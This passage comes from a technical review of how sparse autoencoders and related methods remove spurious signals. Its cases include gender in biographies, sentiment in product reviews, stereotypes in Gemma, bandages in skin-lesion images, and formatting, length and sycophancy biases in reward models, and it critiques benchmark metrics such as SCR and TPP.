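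These findings are compatible with Chanin's. He started measuring at 100 million tokens, after most of the early rise. At the steepest rate of decline he found with ten latents, SCR would fall by less than 0.01 between 100 and 200 million tokens, and by 0.026 between 100 and 500 million. Both are below the threshold for a single run. The earlier experiments were too short to detect a slow decline, so they show only that a trained SAE scores higher than a barely trained one.

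Other differences in the set-up make an exact comparison impossible:

- The 2024 training curves used layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin used layer 12.
- Karvonen and colleagues followed TopK and ReLU SAEs. Chanin followed BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.
- The language-model judge of 2024 protected SAEs from losing useful latents when the list was long, which may explain why 50 latents worked well then.

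The standard number of latents differs between papers. Chanin calls 10 the canonical setting, but *SAEBench*, which he co-wrote, uses 20. The choice matters because the synthetic correlation changes sign somewhere between 20 and 50. The rankings in *SAEBench* held for up to 50 latents, but the two ranges aren't directly comparable. Its SAEs had up to 65,000 latents and Chanin's synthetic ones had 4,096, so 50 latents is a much larger share of the synthetic dictionary. Using 20 would not have avoided the decline during training, since both BatchTopK SAEs lost about 0.07 per billion tokens at that setting.

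The 30 to 40% margins in *SAEBench* are probably reproducible, because they separate SAEs of different types, which SCR could also tell apart in Chanin's experiment. It is less clear what the margins mean. When Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, the Matryoshka SAEs, which lead on SCR in Gemma, were the worst at recovering the true directions. With 20 active latents, their average similarity to the true directions was 0.31, against 0.64 for TopK SAEs.

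Matryoshka SAEs may be better at broad concepts, such as professions, than at the narrow ones that make up most of a dictionary. SCR on biographies tests only the broad ones. A high score would then be useful to someone who wants to remove gender from a classifier, but misleading to someone who wants the best general-purpose SAE.

### The audit's limits and its reception

Chanin's ground truth is how well an SAE recovers a whole dictionary, whereas SCR measures whether someone can isolate one pair of concepts. The two should be related, but a low correlation between them does not prove that SCR is bad at what it was built for. He acknowledges other limits. The training experiments use a single language model and one training seed for each of the four very different SAEs. The synthetic results come from one kind of artificial data, and real activations may behave differently.

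He also audited the measures only in the form that SAEBench uses, so his results do not apply directly to SHIFT. If the perfect SAE did badly because of the old constant, SHIFT with retraining avoids the problem.

The evidence against TPP at small settings is strong, because its noise is as large as its scores and it doesn't track quality. The evidence against SCR with 50 or more latents is nearly as strong. With 10 or 20 latents, the evidence on SCR is mixed. SCR distinguishes very different SAEs, detects broken ones and correlates fairly well with true quality, but its score can fall as training continues and it can't separate close variants.

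Chanin recommends testing on more datasets and making probe training more reliable. Sparse probing became much less noisy when its developers went from five datasets to 113, but SCR would be harder to extend because it needs two labels.

The audit appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, and Chanin kept the advice against SCR and TPP in that version. The other maintainers of SAEBench do not appear to have published a reply, and it is unclear whether they have changed or dropped either score.

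## Tests on other data and other unwanted signals

Few people need a program that tells nurses from professors, so Bias in Bios is useful as a test only if success on it predicts success with other unwanted signals. Researchers have since tried to remove several other signals from text classifiers, chatbots, image classifiers and the models that grade chatbots' answers. Only the test on product reviews keeps the perfect correlation of the ambiguous set, so the others differ from the original experiment in several ways at once.

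### Product reviews

The closest test uses the same probes and score and changes only the text. Karvonen and colleagues used Amazon reviews and made the product category coincide with the customer's sentiment in the training data. They used four pairs of categories: books and CDs, software and electronics, pet supplies and office products, and industrial supplies and toys.

Marks suggested these reviews as a task on which SHIFT might beat word deletion. Sentiment is a better candidate than gender because no short list of words defines it. For example, "It broke after a week" is a complaint with no obviously negative adjective. But many reviews contain words like "great" and "disappointed", and deleting them might still remove much of the signal, though Karvonen and colleagues did not try this.

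They also left out Pythia-70M because probes on it were poor at recognising the product category. When even the oracle can barely do the task, a method has little room to improve. There is therefore no result on the reviews to compare with the best-known SHIFT result, which used Pythia.

Karvonen and colleagues show the review scores for Gemma-2-2B only in a chart, which covers three of the four pairs. They say their findings hold across datasets, which mainly means that the newer SAE types beat the standard one on reviews too. They do not report how closely individual SAEs' rankings on the reviews match those on the biographies, and *SAEBench* combines both datasets in one score.

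In Chanin's audit, one SAE scored 0.208 on the biographies alone and 0.287 on all eight pairs. If the full score is a plain average and the two runs are otherwise comparable, this SAE would score about 0.37 on the reviews alone, almost twice its biography score. One SAE can't show whether the two datasets rank SAEs differently, though, and the biography score is so noisy that comparing rankings would need several runs for each SAE.

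As with the biographies, it is unclear which signal SAEBench removes. It may be sentiment for some pairs and the product category for others. The category is probably the easier signal, since words like "album" and "novel" identify it.

### Race, gender and education in Gemma-2-9B

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether one can remove a stereotype from a model without impairing its ability to recognise the group concerned. SCR does not test this. A model should know that "Lakshmanan" is usually a man's name, but it has no reason to label "engineer" as male.

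They gave Gemma-2-9B, in its version for following instructions, lists of eight names or eight professions and told it to write a label after each one. The labels were two genders, four races or five levels of education. The test used 400 names, 50 for each combination of race and gender, and 41 professions. For names, they measured accuracy. Professions have no correct gender or race, so they measured how far the model's labels for each profession, $P$, were from a reference distribution $R$:

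$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}.$$

For gender and race, $R$ gives every label the same share. For education, $R$ comes from US labour statistics. A value of 0 means that the labels match the reference, and higher values mean more stereotyping.

Shan and Mueller compared two ways to choose which latents to ablate. Attribution, which Marks and colleagues also used, ranks latents by their estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer. Correlation ranks them by how consistently they are active when a given label applies. With each method, Shan and Mueller set the top 100 latents per layer to zero. The table shows the results for latents chosen on the name task (for race and gender) or on the education task.

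| Test | No ablation | Attribution | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names, accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Race stereotypes, KL | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 |
| Gender of names, accuracy | 87.3% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Gender stereotypes, KL | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Education stereotypes, KL | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

Attribution reduced racial stereotyping by a third but lowered accuracy on names by two points, while correlation made the stereotyping worse. For education, correlation did better than attribution. Someone who chose attribution because it worked for race would have increased the error on education by 75%.

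Neither method had much effect on gender, the signal closest to the biographies. The published values only make sense with base-2 logarithms, since one average for race is 1.784 and natural logarithms cannot give more than 1.386 with four labels. On that scale, a model that gave each profession the same gender 94% of the time would score 0.686, and one that did so 93% of the time would score 0.644. Cook, CEO and supervisor account for nearly all of the fall from 0.686 to 0.644, and most of the other 38 professions did not change.

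A weakness of the KL measure is that an ablation can lower it just by making the model less sure of its answers. A model that labelled professions at random would get a perfect score for race and gender. Something like this seems to have happened with education. Before ablation, the model assigned every lawyer a doctorate, which is reasonable because US lawyers normally need a doctoral-level law degree. After the correlation ablation, it gave only 43% of them a doctorate and split the rest between bachelor's and master's degrees. The paper's main text describes the opposite change, a stronger concentration on doctorates. Attribution failed in a different way, with the model answering "Bachelor" for most professions, including for all teachers.

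Shan and Mueller also reversed the prompt, putting the label before the name or profession. The signal, the model and the way of choosing latents stayed the same, but every ablation for race now lowered accuracy on names and increased stereotyping. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, attribution still worked for gender, reducing KL by 24%, but no method reduced education stereotyping.

The result was better on a more natural test, Winogender, which has 720 sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the usual gender of the occupation. Ablating the attribution latents raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, a gain of 24 sentences. The gain over all 720 was only 21 sentences, so the model got about three fewer of the others right. The biographies show the same pattern, with a gain in the conflicting groups and a small loss in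 the aligned groups. The choice of latents made little difference on Winogender, as the best and worst of the paper's four selection methods differed by about three sentences.

The ablated latents have little in common with the pronoun detectors in Pythia-70M. Those that were examined respond to dates, technical prose and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller interpret these as signs of formality that the model associates with competence and therefore with certain groups. The latents may instead help the model follow the rigid list format of the prompts. Attribution ablations made the output about 30% less predictable to another language model, which suggests that they damaged the formatting. If the main experiments ablated latents at every other layer, as the Winogender test did, they zeroed about 2,100 latents, which is too many for a person to read.

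### Bandages and backgrounds in images

In 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers on two datasets in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. One contains photographs of skin lesions, in which a coloured bandage appears with half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The other is the set of birds on swapped backgrounds, here with 95% of the birds on the matching background.

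They trained an SAE on the layer just before the classifier's output. They then used a few images with known group labels to find the latents whose activity correlates best with the bandage or the background. They set the top 1% of these to zero and passed the SAE's reconstruction to the unchanged output layer. The table compares this method's worst-group accuracy with that of two standard remedies. One retrains only the output layer on balanced data, and the other trains on a subset with equal numbers from each group. Each cell gives the results with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group.

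| Images | Network | Untreated | Latents set to zero | Output layer retrained | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9%, 74.8% | 20.6%, 73.0% | 27.7%, 58.1% |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8%, 58.9% | 47.0%, 66.1% | 45.2%, 66.5% |
| Birds | ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3%, 83.6% | 78.4%, 83.4% | 59.0%, 76.2% |
| Birds | AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2%, 50.3% | 58.4%, 57.0% | 53.1%, 72.1% |

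On ResNet50, a fairly modern network, the SAE method is clearly the best when labels are scarce, and more labels don't improve it. On AlexNet, which dates from 2012, it does worse than both other remedies on the birds, even with 25 labels. The bandage is the same for both networks, so the difference must lie in how each network represents it. Ahsan and colleagues suggest the method is most consistent when particular latents clearly represent the shortcut.

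They also ran a version with labelled images from only one class, such as benign lesions with and without a bandage, and it did almost as well in most cases. This is much less information than the usual remedies need, but it is still more than SHIFT has, because these images show the bandage varying while the diagnosis stays the same.

Accuracy on the birds with ResNet50 stayed about the same until more than 70% of the latents were set to zero. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since the number of zeroed latents doesn't need tuning. It also means that the exact choice of latents matters little, because the output layer depends on a small part of the dictionary and the method only has to avoid zeroing that part.

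### Formatting and politeness in reward models

Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score a response by how much people would probably like it. A reward model that gives higher scores to long or flattering answers will lead the chatbot to write them. This problem motivated Marks and colleagues, and since 2025 researchers have started testing ways to remove such preferences from reward models.

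In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) targeted the preference for Markdown, the symbols that produce bold text, headings and lists. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown and then remove the symbols without changing the words. They encoded both versions with ready-made SAEs, looked for latents whose activity rises strongly and consistently when Markdown is present, and zeroed the top ten. One latent they found is active on the double asterisks that mark bold text. Most of the best candidates were in the three layers after the first.

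They tested six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, using a benchmark with the same logic as the balanced set. In its "Easy" pairs the correct answer also has the better formatting, and in its "Hard" pairs the wrong answer has. In the "Normal" pairs both have the same formatting. The averages over the six models are:

| Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (formatting favours the correct answer) | 88.1% | 83.0% |
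| Normal (same formatting) | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard (formatting favours the wrong answer) | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 42 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the method eliminates differences due to formatting. SHIFT with retraining cut the corresponding gap on Pythia from 75 points to 4. Formatting seems at least as easy to detect as gender, so the weaker result probably comes from the set-up. Ablating ten latents in early layers may leave part of the signal in place, and nobody retrained the reward models afterward.

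The results also depended on the model, even though all six reward models share the same ancestor. Sun and colleagues found the ten latents on one model, where zeroing them was safe, and then zeroed them in the other five. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose in all five. In the model called Tulu it rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and the overall average dropped by 6.5 points. Zeroing latents chosen on Tulu itself had raised its average by 1.6 points.

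Sun and colleagues tried one signal besides formatting. Adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and zeroing the politeness latents raised it to 66.0%. But both signals consist of particular phrases or symbols. The paper's main comparison omits the equivalent of word deletion, which would be to strip the Markdown from every answer before the reward model scores it, even though they had already stripped Markdown from answers to create their 500 pairs.

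### Length, hedging and sycophancy

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five biases of reward models without using an SAE. For each bias, they wrote pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted signal and subtracted the average activation vector of one side from that of the other. They then projected the resulting direction out of every vector, as in a single round of iterative nullspace projection.

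For hedging, each pair gave the same answer, once after "The answer is" and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the hedge to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the projection, the models scored direct answers higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly and hedged answers higher when they had not, which is what a user would want.

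Fein and colleagues tested length bias on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with short and long correct ones (about 170 and 480 words). An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected for wordiness when selecting training data. The projection reduced the bias in both directions. It also worked for position bias, a preference that depends on where an answer appears.

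Removing one direction did not work for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) or for the preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues call these biases "high-complexity" and suggest that they are mixed up with real signs of quality, so that removing one direction shifts the bias instead of ending it. The label mostly describes the outcome, because a bias counts as complex if the linear method fails on it. Fein and colleagues do offer separate evidence from iterative nullspace projection, but a developer with a new bias would still have to try the linear method to learn its type.

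The difference between the two groups may depend more on whether someone can write pairs in which only the unwanted signal changes than on whether the signal has telltale words. Length has no telltale words, yet one direction was enough to reduce it. Anyone can lengthen an answer or add a hedge without making it wrong. But "Yes, you're right" is sycophantic after a false claim and correct after a true one, so the same words have to be compared across different questions, and the correctness of the answer changes along with its sycophancy.

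Removing an unwanted signal can also weaken a wanted one that is correlated with it. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 0.2 to length and 1.0 to thoroughness, and that in typical answers each unit of extra length comes with 0.8 units of thoroughness. If a researcher removes the direction in which typical answers vary, $(1, 0.8)$, the weights become $-0.41$ and $0.51$. The model now penalises length and values thoroughness about half as much. If the researcher removes only length, $(1, 0)$, thoroughness keeps its full weight, but long answers still get higher rewards because they are more thorough. Which is better depends on whether people want the correlated quantity, and that can't be determined from activations alone.

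Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, have evidence on sycophancy that looks more encouraging. They change only the last step of a reward model, which multiplies the activation vector by a list of weights $w$. For an attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy, they estimate the direction $C$ in which activations vary along with it and reduce the weights along that direction, with a strength $\lambda$ chosen on validation data:

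$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

They used an edited reward model to train two small chatbots. Training with the original reward model raised one chatbot's sycophancy score from 0.06 to 0.11, while training with the edited one lowered it to 0.03. The quality of its answers was practically the same. The other chatbot showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. These results don't contradict Fein and colleagues, because the edited model combined corrections for several attributes and the scores were low from the start. But they show a benefit in the trained chatbot's behaviour, which is what matters and which none of the experiments on biographies measured.

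Liu and colleagues also come closest to directly testing whether success on one dataset carries over to another. They took the single correction that worked best on their own validation data and applied it to three benchmarks, where it raised accuracy by 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points. When they instead chose a correction for each benchmark, based on which attributes influenced the scores there, the gains were 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

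Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied the ablation while training a language model itself, in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. Fein and colleagues describe it as removing directions found with SAEs to steer fine-tuning away from misaligned behaviour. It resembles the last step of SHIFT, which trains a new probe with the gender latents set to zero, but concept ablation fine-tuning trains the whole model, and the unwanted signal is much broader than a set of pronouns.

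### Latents against plain neurons and directions

Several of these studies compare SAEs with a simpler method, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose. Sun and colleagues report that SAEs are a "prerequisite" for removing the formatting preference. For comparison, they calculated the average difference $d$ between the activations for formatted and plain answers at each layer and subtracted it from the activations. Average accuracy then fell to between 48% and 60%, and in two models the bias reversed, with accuracy of about 20% on Easy pairs and 81% on Hard ones.

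This is a weak baseline because it subtracts the same vector from every answer, whether or not the answer has any formatting. If a formatted answer has a value of 5 on the formatting direction and a plain one has 1, subtracting the average difference of 4 gives 1 and −3, so the two are as far apart as before. The shift changes preferences only through the later, nonlinear layers, and repeating it at each layer probably makes it overshoot. The projection that Fein and colleagues used would set both values to zero. Sun and colleagues did not include a projection in their main comparison, so their result shows that SAEs beat a poor way of using a plain direction.

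Liu and colleagues compared the covariance direction $C$ with the decoder direction for the same attribute, which is the column $d_j$ that their SAE-like network uses to rebuild activations from a latent. Editing along the decoder direction raised accuracy by about half a point on each benchmark, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points for $C$. Since $C$ is calculated from the latent's activity, the latent must have detected the attribute well enough, but its decoder direction was a poor guide to what the reward model relied on. SHIFT and SCR both subtract decoder directions. Their latents come from standard SAEs trained on ordinary text, so the comparison does not transfer exactly, but it is a reason to test a covariance direction on the biographies too.

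*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE latents with neurons in Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, using five datasets that cover news topics, emotions, entity types, parts of speech and encyclopedia categories. The aim was to make the model fail on one category, such as sports news, and leave the others intact, so the paper scored each method by the accuracy lost on the target category minus the average loss on the rest.

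With full masking, which sets the chosen units to zero as SHIFT does, SAE latents did better than neurons in 19 of 40 comparisons, about what chance would give. With gentler methods, SAE latents did better in 38 of 40 comparisons for one method and all 40 for another. The first of these, proposed in the same paper, reduces a unit's activity according to how likely it is that the target category caused it. If an activation of a certain size is three times as common in sports news as in the other three topics combined, the method removes three quarters of it. Full masking removes all of the activity from any chosen unit.

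This is probably because many latents are active for several categories. Among the 80 most active units for each part of speech, about 38% of neurons were common to all four, compared with 18% of latents in a 16,000-latent SAE. Zeroing those shared latents still damages all four categories at once. Fereidouni and colleagues choose units by how active they are on the target category, so they can select shared ones. SCR first subtracts the activity on the other class, which should avoid most of them. The result of 19 out of 40 may therefore be too pessimistic for SCR, but it suggests that SAEs lose some of their advantage when researchers only switch latents on or off.

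In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, simple methods also found spurious correlations about as well as SAEs did. Together with these comparisons, that result gives little reason to expect SAEs to beat a well-chosen plain direction when labelled pairs are available. The case for SAEs is stronger where no such pairs exist. Among the text studies in this section, only the product-review benchmark tested that case, and it uses sentiment or category labels to choose latents.

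### Whether results on one benchmark predict another

Nobody seems to have scored a set of SAE methods on several unwanted signals and calculated how well the scores agree. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, did this for 22 general methods, such as reweighting groups or retraining the output layer, on benchmarks that consist mostly of images.

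They found that the benchmarks often disagree. Worst-group accuracies on the birds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, were only mildly correlated across methods. Between the birds and NICO++, another image benchmark, the correlation was negative, and the best method on the birds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores on both had a standard deviation of about six points, so a lack of spread does not explain the disagreement. In Bell and colleagues' own evaluation on eleven benchmarks, eight different methods came first on at least one. Some of this is chance, because the best of 22 methods will often win by a small margin. Two benchmarks that differ only in their background pictures also had different winners.

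Bell and colleagues argue that benchmarks should agree when they are difficult for the same reason. They name three things that determine this: how often the label and the unwanted signal occur together, how easily a model learns the unwanted signal, and how easily it learns the intended one. To combine them in one number, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on the small groups, and compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst group:

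$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{normal model})}.$$

A high $K$ means that the unwanted signal causes much of the difficulty. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for the birds dataset, but −0.47 for NICO++, where the spurious correlation causes little of the difficulty. Benchmarks with similar values of $K$ tended to rank the methods similarly, with some exceptions. Bell and colleagues therefore advise choosing the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem.

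By these three criteria, the biographies are an unusual case. The correlation is perfect, the unwanted signal is very easy to learn, and so is the intended one, since the oracle reaches 93%. Sycophancy in a reward model is nearly the opposite. It coincides with good answers only some of the time, it is hard to identify, and judging whether an answer is correct can be harder still. If Bell and colleagues are right, a ranking of methods on the biographies should carry over best to tasks like detecting bandages in photographs of skin lesions, and worst to the cases safety researchers have in mind.

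Their number cannot be calculated for the ambiguous set, because the reweighted model gives each group a weight inversely proportional to its size, and two of the four groups have no members. It could be calculated for a version with a few female professors and male nurses in the training data, which would allow comparison with the other benchmarks on the same scale.
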